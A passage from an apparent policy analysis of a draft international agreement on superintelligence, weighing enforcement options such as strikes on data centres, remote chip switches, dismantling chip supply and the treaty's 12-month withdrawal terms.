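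Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. All three targeted state programmes in countries without nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence that China would dare to bomb a private data centre in Virginia, or that the United States would keep its promise not to retaliate.

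An attack might stop a training run, but it would be useless once someone had copied the weights elsewhere. Remote switches inside the chips could stop a run with much less danger of war. The draft allows for such switches, and its commentary suggests the United States and China could each hold one for the other's chips. However, Scher and colleagues think secure controls of this kind would take two to five years to develop. A rival could also misuse the switches in a crisis.

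Fewer chips would give more warning. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing chips and the chip industry, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. They chose to keep the chips, despite the shorter warning time, so that people could go on using existing AI models.

The draft also makes it hard to leave after a breach. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters, and the state remains subject to protective actions afterwards. These terms help an agreement survive a single breach, but they also bind a state for a year after a rival's company has gained a model that nobody can take back. Negotiators could let injured states suspend only the rules that a leak had made pointless, such as a ban on holding weights that anyone can now download, and keep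 the training cap in force.
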